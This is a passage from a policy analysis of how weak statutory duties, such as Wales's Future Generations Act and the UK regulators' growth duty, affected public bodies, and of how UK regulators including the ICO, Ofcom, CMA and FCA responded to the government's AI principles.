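The Act created a Future Generations Commissioner to promote all this and requires the Auditor General for Wales to examine how bodies apply it. Councils, health boards and fire services must also jointly assess their area's well-being and write a plan every five years.

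The Welsh Act is a useful check on the Lords committee's diagnosis because it has much of what the English biodiversity duty lacked in 2018: stronger wording, official guidance, regular reports, outside audits and a commissioner whose job is to raise awareness of it. If those were the main things missing, Welsh public bodies should have changed a good deal.

### What the courts made of the Welsh Act

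Enforcement is the only item on the committee's list that the Act does not clearly provide. In 2019 parents tried to use the Act to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing a school, Cymer Afan Comprehensive. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reported that Mrs Justice Lambert dismissed the case. She saw no arguable case that the Act did more than set a target duty that was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and applied to a class of people, not to individuals. She added that the council had complied anyway, because the closure was consistent with its published objectives. The parents' barrister called the Act "virtually useless".

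Stokes and Smyth count three High Court judges, in two cases, who took the view that judicial review can't enforce the Act. They consider this too sweeping because the Act contains several kinds of duty. The duty to "carry out sustainable development" is vague, but a court could check whether a body has published its objectives as easily as it checks a deadline. The requirement to take account of the five ways of working is similar to the duties to have regard that judges already enforce. Even the duty to take reasonable steps might be enforceable to some extent if a body flatly contradicted the steps in its own published statement.

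Their reading is plausible, and it fits how courts have treated similar wording in other Acts. Sophie Howe, the Commissioner at the time, also said the school case ended at too early a stage to set a precedent. But no claimant has yet won on this basis. Groups that tried to use the Act against planning decisions on fast food outlets also failed, according to evidence in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee.

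### What the auditors found

The Auditor General reported on the Act in 2020 and again in 2025, in Audit Wales' *No time to lose*, which drew on five years of audits. These reports are better evidence than most of what the Lords committee had, because the auditors examined individual bodies and did not depend on volunteers or campaigners.

Public bodies' records changed the most. By 2025 most bodies had built their well-being objectives into their main corporate strategy, although a few had objectives that seemed to have "sat on the shelf". When the auditors first visited four new regional committees of councils in 2022, some of the people they met seemed unaware of their duties under the Act. Only two of the four committees published their objectives on time.

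The Senedd committee also concluded that bodies were meeting their planning and reporting duties adequately. But the Welsh Local Government Association told the committee that people often ignored the reports. The Vale of Glamorgan council complained that preparing the local assessment and plan took nearly half of every five-year cycle, which left less time to work on the problems in the plan.

There is also decent evidence that the Act changed how some bodies make decisions. Audit Wales found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and day-to-day decisions across Welsh public services. Neath Port Talbot council, which had closed the school, later used 1,694 survey responses, focus groups and interviews to draft its objectives, then asked for views on the draft. Audit Wales (2026) reported that the Welsh Revenue Authority, which collects devolved taxes, studied how other bodies had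 set their objectives and asked the Commissioner for advice.

Other bodies gave the Act little or no explicit consideration. The auditors could not identify any overall trend since 2020 in how well bodies involved the public. They also found that much work remained in financial planning, workforce planning and the management of buildings and land, which put strategy into practice. The Welsh Government, which had proposed the Act, could not show clearly how it had applied the Act's central principle when setting its own objectives, so the auditors could not assess this.

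What bodies decided is easiest to see in their spending. The Act tells them to consider prevention, and preventing illness or crime usually means spending money now to save more later. Spending on hospitals and other secondary care rose by 39% after inflation between 2014-15 and 2022-23, but spending on primary care, which does much of the preventive work, stayed roughly level. (Health boards do not categorise primary care spending consistently, so that comparison is approximate.) Council budgets show a similar pattern:

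| Council service in Wales | Change in gross spending after inflation, 2014-15 to 2023-24 |
|---|---|
| Children and family social services | +48% |
| Social services for adults under 65 | +26% |
| Social services for older people | +25% |
| Schools | +8% |
| Trading standards and consumer protection | −20% |
| Culture and heritage | −21% |
| Libraries | −30% |
| Community safety | −36% |

Audit Wales chose some of these services because they had grown a lot, and others because they had shrunk a lot and did regulatory or preventive work, so the table exaggerates the contrast. Councils were also under severe pressure because their core funding fell slightly after inflation over the period while demand for social care rose. A council can't turn away a child who needs protection in order to keep a library open. The cuts to prevention might have been deeper without the Act. England, which has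 no such Act, would be the obvious comparison, but its councils are funded under different rules.

Still, spending moved away from prevention even though the law asked public bodies to put it first. This seems consistent with the views of officials in Meers's experiment, who doubted that a weak duty would do much without new money. Audit Wales recommended that the Welsh Government look for more ways to encourage investment in prevention. The government rejected this, partly because it prefers to let local bodies decide how to use their funding.

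Results are the hardest to attribute to the Act. The number of homeless people in temporary accommodation in Wales rose from 3,577 in August 2020 to 11,203 in January 2025. BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reported that adults' life satisfaction and anxiety were getting worse. Derek Walker, who became Commissioner in 2023, told the Senedd committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals. This evidence doesn't show that the Act did harm or had no effect, because the same years included a pandemic and a sharp rise in living costs. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it was difficult to trace a policy back to the Act, which also makes claims of success hard to support.

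### The Commissioner's powers

The Commissioner can advise public bodies, but his strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. The body under review must provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to follow them. Howe used this power twice, and no other Commissioner has used it. Reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules means that Walker can no longer save up for one. The economist Calvin Jones pointed out that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion.

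Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act. If so, counting only the two reviews understates the effect of the power to conduct them.

The Commissioner's office seems to have made the Act well known among the people it works with. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that over 80% of people in the office's stakeholder survey had a good understanding of the Act. These stakeholders presumably already deal with the office, however, and the Senedd committee found that public awareness was low.

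The committee's witnesses were fairly evenly split over whether the Act needed tougher enforcement. Howe, the Auditor General and several public bodies broadly preferred to encourage a change of culture, and some of the bodies feared that sanctions would make people concentrate on compliance. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, said that implementing the Act already often led to "tick-box exercises or greenwashing". Two researchers warned against making enforcement too strong. Israel once had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation, and the post lasted only one term.

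In March 2026 the committee recommended, as a middle course, that the next Welsh Government consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court. A group of parents would then no longer have to pay for the case themselves. Lambert's ruling would still apply, so the Commissioner would probably do better to rely on the narrower duties that Stokes and Smyth identify. He might, for instance, win against a health board that had set its budget without considering prevention at all, though the board could later adopt the same budget.

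## What audits found when regulators had to consider economic growth

The English and Welsh duties on nature and well-being mostly applied to councils, health boards and government departments. The growth duty is a closer comparison for AI because it applies to regulators. Since 2017 it has required dozens of them to consider economic growth when they use their powers, and auditors have asked them what they did in response.

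### From a code to a duty

An earlier law required regulators to have regard to an official code of practice. Under the code, they were supposed to allow, or even encourage, economic progress and intervene only where there was a clear case for protection. A government review of the code later found that regulators treated growth as secondary to the duties in their own statutes. Ministers responded with an Act of Parliament that required regulators to consider growth itself, a modest step beyond having to consider a code that mentioned it.

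Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires a regulator to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. The UK government's *Government response to the Regulating for Growth consultation* adds that regulators must intervene only when needed, and proportionately. That overstates the Act, which only requires them to consider the importance of doing so. Ministers described the duty more cautiously to Parliament, saying that it "does not mandate particular actions" and does not rank above a regulator's other duties (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

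The duty covers most national regulators but not councils, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty*. The duty originally left out the bodies that regulate prices and competition in the utilities, but in May 2024 the government extended it to three of them: Ofcom (communications), Ofgem (energy) and Ofwat (water).

In December 2024 the new prime minister and two colleagues wrote to 17 regulators, asking each to propose five reforms that would support growth. The Treasury's action plan of March 2025 set a target of cutting businesses' administrative costs from regulation by a quarter, or about £5.6 billion a year. It also listed 60 pledges from the 17 regulators, roughly half of which they had already announced or started.

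### Forty regulators that reported a change

The best evidence on the duty is *Regulating for growth* (2026) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament. In July and August 2025, its auditors surveyed the 61 bodies that the Department for Business and Trade believed the duty covered. They received 56 replies, a much better response than the Equality and Human Rights Commission had for its survey on the socio-economic duty. They also interviewed officials in the responsible departments and held 15 interviews with regulators. The results rest on the regulators' own accounts, because the auditors did not check what the regulators had done.

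Forty of the 56 (71%) said they had done something differently as a result of the duty. The NAO asked those 40 what they had changed, and they could give several answers:

| Change the regulator reported | Share of the 40 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board meetings | 60% | 24 |
| Changed governance arrangements | 38% | 15 |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% | 14 |
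| Started a new activity | 35% | 14 |
| Introduced training | 35% | 14 |
| Reported publicly on the duty | 33% | 13 |
| Set up a new team | 15% | 6 |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% | 5 |
| Stopped an activity | 8% | 3 |

Most of these changes concern what regulators record or how they decide. Only about five regulators, 9% of those who replied, said they had changed a regulatory decision. The true number could be higher, because 22 regulators also chose "other" and described changes such as new strategic objectives or tools for businesses. It could also be lower, because the regulators answered a few months after the prime minister had told them to prioritise growth and may have been reluctant to admit ignoring a growth duty. They also had to judge for themselves which changes the duty had caused.

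The largest decision in the NAO's report shows how hard it is to tell what the growth duty changed. Ofgem told the auditors that the duty had "contributed" to its decision to speed up an additional £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. But Ofgem also has climate duties, and ministers wanted new power lines anyway. "Contributed" could mean that the duty had a large effect because it settled an argument inside Ofgem, or that it had very little because Ofgem would have approved the same projects a month later without it.

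Some regulators told the NAO that the duty had helped shift their culture and empowered them to make decisions that favour growth. Just over half of the 40 regulators that had acted on the duty found it helpful to have it in legislation. This is similar to what Meers's officials said about legal force giving junior staff leverage over their managers, although nearly half of the 40 did not say that the duty's legal status helped.

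Ten other bodies told the NAO that the growth duty did not apply to them. The department agreed about only two, so eight were still in dispute eight years after the duty took effect. Businesses were unsure as well. In 2025 or 2026 Online Travel UK, a travel industry group, asked for the rail regulator to have an explicit growth duty, which it already had.

### Why the effect on growth is unknown

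The NAO could not say whether the duty had made a material difference to growth, because the government had not collected the data. From 2017 to 2023 the business department did not monitor how regulators responded. A 2016 Act had given ministers the power to demand annual reports, but they never used it. In 2024 the department tried a voluntary form instead. Only 18 of 60 regulators returned a complete one, and their answers varied too much to compare.

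Parliamentary hearings had not made up for the lack of reports on the growth duty. The NAO searched the transcripts of select committee hearings since 2013, in which the relevant regulators had appeared 1,084 times, and found four hearings that mentioned the duty. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had blamed the failure of the biodiversity duty partly on a lack of reports. Ministers made the same omission with the growth duty, which they cared about much more.

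Better reports would have solved only part of the problem. If a food regulator approved a new product six months sooner because of the duty, the time saved would be easy to measure, but the economy would grow only if the product added to what people produce and buy rather than just replacing something else. Dan Elliott of the consultancy Frontier Economics told the Lords that the evidence linking regulation to growth was "pretty slim" except where regulation corrects a market failure.

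A few regulators have reported figures for individual measures. The Information Commissioner's Office launched an online tool in August 2024 that writes privacy notices for small organisations, and estimated that the tool saved businesses £2.93 million in 2024-25. In April 2025 the Environment Agency began letting some permit-holders run low-risk research trials without formally changing their permits. By October it had received 13 applications, granted 11 and been told of four trials. These measures changed what the regulators do, but the figures don't show what would have happened without the duty to consider economic growth.

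The dates count against the duty in some other cases. The NAO described six examples of regulators supporting innovation. Ofgem set up its advice service for innovators in 2016, eight years before it came under the growth duty. The Financial Conduct Authority started helping would-be banks with their applications in 2013, ten years before it had any growth objective. (The NAO offered these as good practice, not as proof that the duty worked.)

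The effects of more specific programmes have been easier to trace. The government estimated that it cut the cost of regulation to business by £10 billion between 2010 and 2015, and the NAO found that ten changes accounted for over 90% of this. One of them reduced the audit requirements for small companies. The estimate was the government's own and measured costs rather than growth, but ministers can at least identify the firms that no longer have to pay for an audit.

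### What the Lords heard

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026) was blunter than the NAO, referring to the "limited impact of the existing Growth Duty". The committee based this judgement on 124 written submissions and evidence from 29 witnesses, and did not measure the duty's effects itself. Its conclusion is compatible with the NAO's survey, since a regulator can discuss growth at its board and add it to its criteria without changing its decisions much.

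Regulators gave the committee reasons for carrying on as before. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, had put safety "above all else" in line with its legislation. Katie Pettifer, who runs the Food Standards Agency, likewise described an overriding objective to protect public health. A duty to have regard to economic growth allows both regulators to keep these priorities.

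Other regulators saw no conflict. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, thought growth complemented his office's other responsibilities. Lawrence Tallon of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency thought that getting medicines to patients on time already supported the life sciences industry. He was comfortable with a stronger duty but didn't expect it to "massively change" what his agency did. They may well be right, but a regulator that believes its ordinary work promotes growth can comply with the duty without changing anything. The Computer and Communications Industry Association feared that regulators would describe whatever they had already decided as good for growth.

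The committee put much of the blame on ministers, who had asked for growth without saying what regulators should give up for it. The NAO gave the example of relaxing mortgage affordability rules, which lets more people buy homes but may lead more of them to lose those homes later. Regulators tend to be blamed when things go wrong and seldom get credit when an investment goes well, so they have good reason to be cautious. Blair McDougall, the minister for small business, said that when the government asked regulators to prioritise growth, they asked what it meant, which he called "completely fair".

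Dan Corry, who had reviewed environmental regulation for the government, thought politicians preferred to leave such trade-offs to regulators. The committee wanted ministers to say which objective should take priority and to give regulators political backing for the risks. The free-market Prosperity Institute's *The regulatory growth duty is hampering growth* goes further, calling the duty a "fig leaf" for politicians who change nothing. This resembles the blame-avoidance theory that Meers tested, but the institute offers an argument rather than a study.

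### Financial regulation before and after the 2008 crisis

Financial regulators had a duty of this kind much earlier. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave the Financial Services Authority, then the main City regulator, four objectives, including market confidence and consumer protection. The authority also had to have regard to seven other matters, including the efficient use of resources and the desirability of maintaining the UK's competitive position. This wording was as weak as that of the growth duty, and competitiveness was only one of the seven matters.

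After the banking crisis of 2008, several official accounts concluded that Britain's Financial Services Authority had cared too much about competitiveness. In a 2010 consultation on replacing the authority, the Treasury argued that excessive concern for competitiveness had led people to accept "light-touch" regulation, and that this was one reason regulation had failed. In its 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the authority acknowledged that it had put too few resources into supervising the bank. It also described sustained political pressure to regulate lightly and to remember London's competitive position. In 2005, for example, the prime minister, Tony Blair, had complained publicly that respectable companies saw the authority as a serious hindrance.

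Parliament replaced the authority in 2013 and left the competitiveness duty out of its successors' founding objectives. A weak duty seems to have had far too much effect, but the inquiries had no way to separate its effect from that of political pressure, which pushed in the same direction for years. Most regulators at the time also believed that markets largely corrected themselves. Banks also failed in several countries where this Act did not apply, though some of those countries were competing for financial business too.

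In 2023 Parliament brought competitiveness back as part of a secondary objective for the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. Both must now support the UK economy's international competitiveness and growth as far as they reasonably can while pursuing their main objectives. This is stronger than a duty to have regard, because it requires them to act on growth when their other objectives allow it.

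Another Lords committee chose this objective for its first major inquiry and published its findings, *Growing pains*, in June 2025. The committee acknowledged that the objective had encouraged both regulators to consider the wider impact of their actions, according to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords committee publishes report on barriers to growth and competitiveness* (2025). But it also complained of an "entrenched culture of risk aversion" and found that neither regulator clearly understood the cumulative burden of its rules, as City AM's *City regulators’ growth mandate ‘pointless’ without major reform* reported. The law firm Freshfields (2025) noted that the committee had received only limited evidence on how the regulators could help the economy outside finance.

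The committee wanted the government to track the objective's effect on the real economy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Lords Committee report Growing pains clarity and culture change required* (2025). So far there is better evidence of small savings than of that wider effect. In September 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed scrapping 37 reporting forms for banks, a change it expected would save them about £26 million a year. The objective may have prompted this, but the authority was also gaining powers over reporting rules inherited from the European Union, and without those powers it would have had less to scrap.

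Before 2008, the City of London's financial regulator had only a weak duty to consider competitiveness, yet inquiries concluded that it had given competitiveness too much weight. Its successors have a stronger duty, and a committee has concluded that they give it too little. If the wording of the duty were the main influence on regulators, we would expect the opposite criticisms. The change between the two periods was a financial crisis that made caution look sensible. Financial firms' complaints about caution are not neutral, however, because firms benefit from lighter rules.

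### Ofgem and sustainability

In 2000, Parliament made protecting consumers Ofgem's main objective and told the regulator to have regard to ministers' social and environmental guidance. Parliament added a secondary duty to contribute to sustainable development in 2004 and made that duty more prominent in 2008. In 2010 it changed the main objective, stating that consumers' interests include lower greenhouse gas emissions. A 2023 Act added consumers' interest in the UK meeting its legal target for 2050. Ministers' repeated requests for new wording suggest that they did not think the earlier wording was enough.

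In the same period, Ofgem substantially changed how it regulates the companies that run gas and electricity networks. Previously, it had mainly limited their charges and let them profit by cutting costs. In 2010, after a two-year review, it adopted a system that also rewards innovation and results, including environmental ones.

The sustainability duty may have contributed, but Ofgem had other reasons to change. The Climate Change Act passed in 2008, and ministers needed the networks to connect many wind farms. Network companies earn a return on what they build, so they had little reason to resist building more. The main pressure against building more came from household bills. As in finance before 2008, the duty pushed the regulator in much the same direction as the powerful interests around it, so it is hard to tell what the duty added.

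### The same duty under different pressure

The NAO's survey can be used to roughly separate the effect of the growth duty from that of political pressure. Ten of the 56 regulators that replied were key regulators in the Treasury's action plan. They had received the prime minister's letter and faced twice-yearly performance reviews by cabinet ministers. The other 46 had the same duty but much less attention from ministers. Eight of the ten key regulators reported discussing the duty at board meetings. Subtracting them from the survey total implies that about 16 of the other 46, or 35%, did so.

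The wording of the duty can't explain this gap, because it was the same for both groups. Political attention can explain it, but so can other differences between the groups. The government picked the key regulators because it thought their work mattered for growth, so their boards had more reason to discuss growth even before the letter arrived. The key regulators are also generally larger. With only ten regulators in one group, two or three different answers would have narrowed the gap considerably.

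Some regulators in the action plan had no growth duty, including the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigates mergers and monopolies. In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he would make sure regulators, especially the economic and competition regulators, took growth seriously. On 16 January 2025 ministers told a meeting of regulators that growth was the government's "absolute top priority". Five days later the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

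By March ministers were praising the CMA for having "already taken substantial action", according to Parallel Parliament's *New Approach to Ensure Regulations and Regulators Support Growth* (2025). They cited its use of the "4Ps" (pace, predictability, proportionality and process) in digital markets. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, later told the Lords that predictability mattered because uncertainty can discourage investment.

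The CMA turned towards growth without having a growth duty, but replacing its chair may not have been the cause. Cardell announced a review of how the CMA handles mergers in November 2024, two months before Bokkerink left, though a month after Starmer's speech. Other regulators, including those with the duty, will also have noticed Bokkerink's replacement. If a regulator with the duty changed its decisions in the spring of 2025, it could truthfully tell the NAO that it had acted on the duty, even if its chair was mostly worried about being replaced.

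Money and legal powers are easier to distinguish from the duty because regulators told the NAO that resources and legislation were the main obstacles to putting the duty into practice. Until 2025, for instance, the Food Standards Agency needed separate legislation to authorise each new food, however much regard it had to growth. Parliament had to approve a change in the law before the agency could work faster. The government also provided £1.6 million for the agency's scheme to test how to regulate meat grown from cells.

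Funding on its own has had mixed results. The Regulators' Pioneer Fund awarded £25.7 million in its first three rounds to regulators and councils for projects that support innovation. Early evaluations found little sign of new products or services in the near term, though an interim evaluation of the third round found some change in culture among participating regulators.

### When ministers and industry already agree

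A weak duty may work better when ministers and industry already want the outcome it promotes. Businesses were happy for regulators to consider growth, and 71% of the regulators that replied to the NAO reported some change. By contrast, a former director at Defra could hardly recall anyone considering the biodiversity duty, and protecting wildlife often conflicts with what a developer wants. The City's regulator before 2008 is also consistent with this explanation.

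The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody surveyed public bodies about the biodiversity duty as the NAO surveyed regulators about growth. Business also supported the growth duty from the start, but the department responsible barely followed it up for the first six years. If industry support were enough, there should have been more effects to report from that period. Ministers' active interest may matter more. The NAO did not ask regulators when they made their changes. If most came after December 2024, that would suggest the letter and the reviews had more effect than the Act.

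Ministers do not always push for growth. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that governments face persistent pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses and consumers rather than departments' budgets. The pressure is greatest after a disaster. Between December 2019 and August 2023, while the growth duty was in force, new regulations added £17 billion a year to business costs, although the government aimed to keep those costs level. Departments and Parliament, which the growth duty does not bind, make most such rules.

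A duty that works only when everyone important already agrees with it may not add much. Its main use might be legal protection, which some regulators felt they lacked when the government asked them to consider the AI principles. Lord Willetts, who chairs the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, told the Lords that a stronger duty could give regulators "greater legal back-up" for focusing on growth. This would matter most to a regulator that already wanted to act but whose lawyers were worried about the legal risk.

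The government has since decided that the existing duty is too weak. In May 2026 it announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen the duty and back it with "statutory ministerial steers" (Regulation Tomorrow, *Regulation action plan progress report July 2026*, 2026). City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* reports that ministers would be able to define what growth means for different regulators, and quotes the government as promising a mandate to "prioritise growth". The government also said that regulators must continue to "prioritise their core duties" (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, *King’s Speech 2026 briefing*, 2026), so a regulator whose core duty conflicts with growth will still need someone to tell it which comes first.

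Ministers have also started to give regulators much narrower instructions. The UK government's *Regulators Growth Goals 26 27* tells the Civil Aviation Authority to help drone operators get approvals more quickly and consistently, and to compare its approach with that of regulators abroad. Anyone can later check how long the approvals took. In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, found that the two departments in charge of the wider programme had no "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation to business, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

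Several of the regulators that the government asked to apply its AI principles are under the growth duty, including Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the medicines regulator. When one of them decides whether to require expensive safety tests of an AI product, the law requires it to consider growth and whether the tests are necessary and proportionate. The regulator's own statute may well require it to protect the public, and that duty can come first. But if the statute doesn't clearly cover AI, the developer's lawyers can cite an Act of Parliament in favour of growth against an official who has only a white paper to support the tests.

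## What UK regulators did with the government's AI principles

Regulators' clearest response to the five AI principles was to publish plans at ministers' request. Between 2023 and 2026, several regulators also investigated or questioned companies that build frontier models, using data protection, competition and online safety law. They would probably have done most of this work without the white paper.

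### Thirteen plans

The request left regulators a lot of room. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, asked Ofcom in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications* (2024) to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. She wrote that the framework was non-statutory "for the time being" and that Ofcom, as an independent regulator, could best judge what the update should contain. She suggested including examples of steps to adopt the principles, the number of staff working on AI and the budget for it. She was also happy for regulators to "signpost pre-existing material", so a regulator could respond without doing anything new.

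The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists 13 plans, from bodies as different as the Bank of England, the nuclear regulator and the schools inspectorate. That was a good response to a request with no legal force. The business department got a much poorer response that year when it asked regulators to report on the growth duty, which does bind them. Donelan, a cabinet minister, published her AI request, so anyone could see who had failed to reply. Few people would notice if a regulator didn't return a form to the business department. Donelan had also written to regulators that were likely to have something to say about AI. The government also offered help, including £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills.

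### How four regulators answered

The data protection, communications, competition and financial regulators reported the most AI work. All four belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where they share research and coordinate their work.

| Regulator | What it did with the five principles | Nearest thing to a new commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Matched each one to existing data protection law | Carry on consulting about generative AI |
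| Ofcom | Linked them to projects it had already started | Use them to assess AI risks |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Listed them in a footnote and promoted six of its own | Look harder at AI partnerships, as it had announced 18 days earlier |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Listed the existing rules that fitted each one | Repeat a survey of firms and explore an AI testing scheme |

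The ICO wrote that it already had "active experience of implementing the aims and objectives" of the principles, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Ashfords' *The ICO's strategic approach to regulating AI* reports that it recommended no new AI legislation. The ICO's position was reasonable, because data protection law has required fairness, transparency, security and accountability for years. But if the law already required all this, the principles could change little about how the ICO regulated AI. *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance* (Simon, Levi and colleagues, 2024) takes a more favourable view, describing the ICO as driving the principles forward.

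Ofcom (2024) called the principles a "useful lens". The projects it linked to them included a paper on personalised pricing from August 2020, more than two years before the white paper. Another project, a note from April 2023, came out within weeks of the white paper, but it reminded broadcasters that the existing Broadcasting Code already covered AI-generated media.

Ofcom's one promise about its own decisions was to keep using the principles to assess AI risks and, where appropriate, to inform its response. If officials kept that promise, the principles changed Ofcom's decision-making a little, but the wording is too loose for outsiders to check. Ofcom also encouraged companies to adopt the principles "where possible". Public lawyers at HSF Kramer found Ofcom's plan "fairly generic", though they thought Ofcom probably knew this area better than any other regulator.

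The CMA (2024) pointed to its 2021 paper on algorithms and AI. It said its work on foundation models began with an internal exercise in 2022 that identified them as a possible threat to competition. Foundation models are large, general models on which other companies build products, and the most capable ones are frontier models. The CMA had since written its own six principles (access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability), which it said complemented the government's five. Green noted in *Competition and Markets Authority releases ‘strategic update’ on its approach to AI* that much of the plan reflected a paper the CMA had published earlier that month.

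The FCA's *AI Update* was the most thorough in connecting the principles to binding rules. Under fairness, for example, it cited the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The FCA mostly planned research, such as a third survey with the Bank of England on machine learning in finance. The law firm BCLP complained that the document "fails to materially advance our practical understanding" of how the FCA would regulate AI.

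When the FCA makes rules, an Act of Parliament requires it to have regard to whether the burden on firms is proportionate to the expected benefits. The FCA also said this duty would inform any future intervention on AI.

The plans changed what regulators recorded and made some information easier to find. The CMA reported that its data and technology unit had more than 80 staff. The FCA said it had recruited over 75 data scientists, and explained that it described its capability because ministers had encouraged it to. Donelan had suggested that regulators include their AI budgets, but the CMA gave no figure. A company reading all four plans would have learned which existing laws the regulators thought applied to AI, but hardly anything about what it should do differently.

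### Personal data and generative AI

The ICO had started acting on generative AI before Donelan wrote her letter. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, including children, as data protection law requires when a company plans a high-risk use of personal data. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The ICO pursued Snap, which offered the chatbot to the public, rather than OpenAI, the frontier developer whose model it ran on.

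In January 2024 the ICO began a series of consultations on how data protection law applies to generative AI. The first covered when developers may collect personal data from the web to train their models, which directly concerns frontier developers.

A few months later the ICO did get a frontier developer to change its plans. In June 2024 Meta agreed to the ICO's request to pause its plan to train AI models on British adults' Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed in September after making it easier for users to object. The ICO stressed that it had not approved the training.

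Ireland's data protection regulator made a similar request on behalf of users in the European Union, and Meta paused there at the same time. Ireland enforces very similar data protection law but never had the UK's five principles. This suggests that the ICO didn't need the principles to act as it did, though the comparison is imperfect because Meta may have found it easier to pause everywhere once one regulator objected.

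### Partnerships between AI companies

The CMA published its first report on foundation models in September 2023 and an update in April 2024. By then it was worried that the sector was "developing in ways that risk negative market outcomes" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb, *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models*, 2024). Its strongest concern was that a few large technology companies could control both the things developers need, such as computing power, and the products through which people use AI. A company in that position might invest in a promising rival and then steer it.

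The CMA used its merger powers under the Enterprise Act 2002 to examine several such deals. In December 2023 it asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. During 2024 it looked at Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral, Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. It cleared the Inflection deal and found that the others did not qualify for a merger investigation. The decision on OpenAI came last, in March 2025.

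In October 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects people, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's attitude to AI was deregulatory. As one of several signs of this, he said the Competition and Markets Authority had dropped its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after a former Amazon executive replaced the regulator's chair.

The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI came after its chair was replaced, but that doesn't show that the new chair caused it. Under the previous chair, the CMA had already decided that the Mistral and Anthropic deals fell outside its merger powers. In the OpenAI case, it reasoned that Microsoft had gained influence over the company in 2019 and had not since taken control, so there was no new merger to investigate. Political pressure may have made the CMA more willing to accept that argument, but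 the earlier decisions suggest it could have reached the same result anyway.

The AI principles probably played no part in the CMA's decision to look at these deals. Its work on foundation models grew out of the 2022 exercise, and its powers came from competition law. The US Federal Trade Commission, to which the UK principles did not apply, also demanded information about partnerships from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic in January 2024.

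The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the CMA's own six principles, like the government's five, aren't legally binding, and that the CMA could only urge companies to follow them. But the CMA added that it was ready to use its new consumer protection powers to raise standards in AI markets. A company that ignored the transparency principle could still be investigated under consumer law if it misled its customers.

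Parliament approved those powers in 2024, along with a regime for very large digital companies. The regime lets the CMA set rules for how a designated company behaves and test how its algorithms work. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google's search business, including the AI-written summaries above the results. The CMA can now impose requirements on Google without showing that the company has broken an existing rule, so the designation may matter more to a frontier developer than any of the merger inquiries.

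### Ofcom and Grok

In January 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into the social media platform X over sexualised images made with its built-in chatbot, Grok. Ofcom says it was the first national regulator to do so. Grok's developer, xAI, builds frontier models, so this is probably the best-known UK regulatory action to involve one.

Ofcom acted under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers search engines, pornography sites and platforms where users share content with one another. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom first asks whether a service is one of those three kinds, and then whether the content is illegal or harmful to children. X meets the first test because its users post to each other. Ofcom also investigated whether X had properly taken people's privacy into account, as the Act requires.

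Breeze added that some AI chatbots and image generators "do not fall squarely within" the online safety rules. If xAI had offered Grok only as a separate app with no sharing, Ofcom would have had much weaker legal grounds to act, even if people had made the same images. The government's safety principle would have applied either way, but Ofcom can't fine anyone for ignoring it. The government has since moved to give Ofcom further powers.

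Ofcom's statutory duty and widespread anger over the images explain the Grok case well enough without the white paper. Officials may have mentioned the AI principles, but these would have added little to an Act that already required platforms to deal with illegal images.

Ofcom had fewer options when the model itself was the concern. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities caused alarm, Ofcom worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to warn the communications companies it regulates. It could tell a phone network to prepare for better-equipped attackers, but it had no say over when or how Anthropic released the model. Breeze told the committee that contact with AISI was very useful because Ofcom does "not have powers into that upstream layer".

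### A second request, about growth

In 2026 ministers again asked regulators to explain their work on AI, this time focusing on how they would support "AI-powered innovation". Ofcom and the ICO published responses, according to Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes Strategic Approach to AI*.

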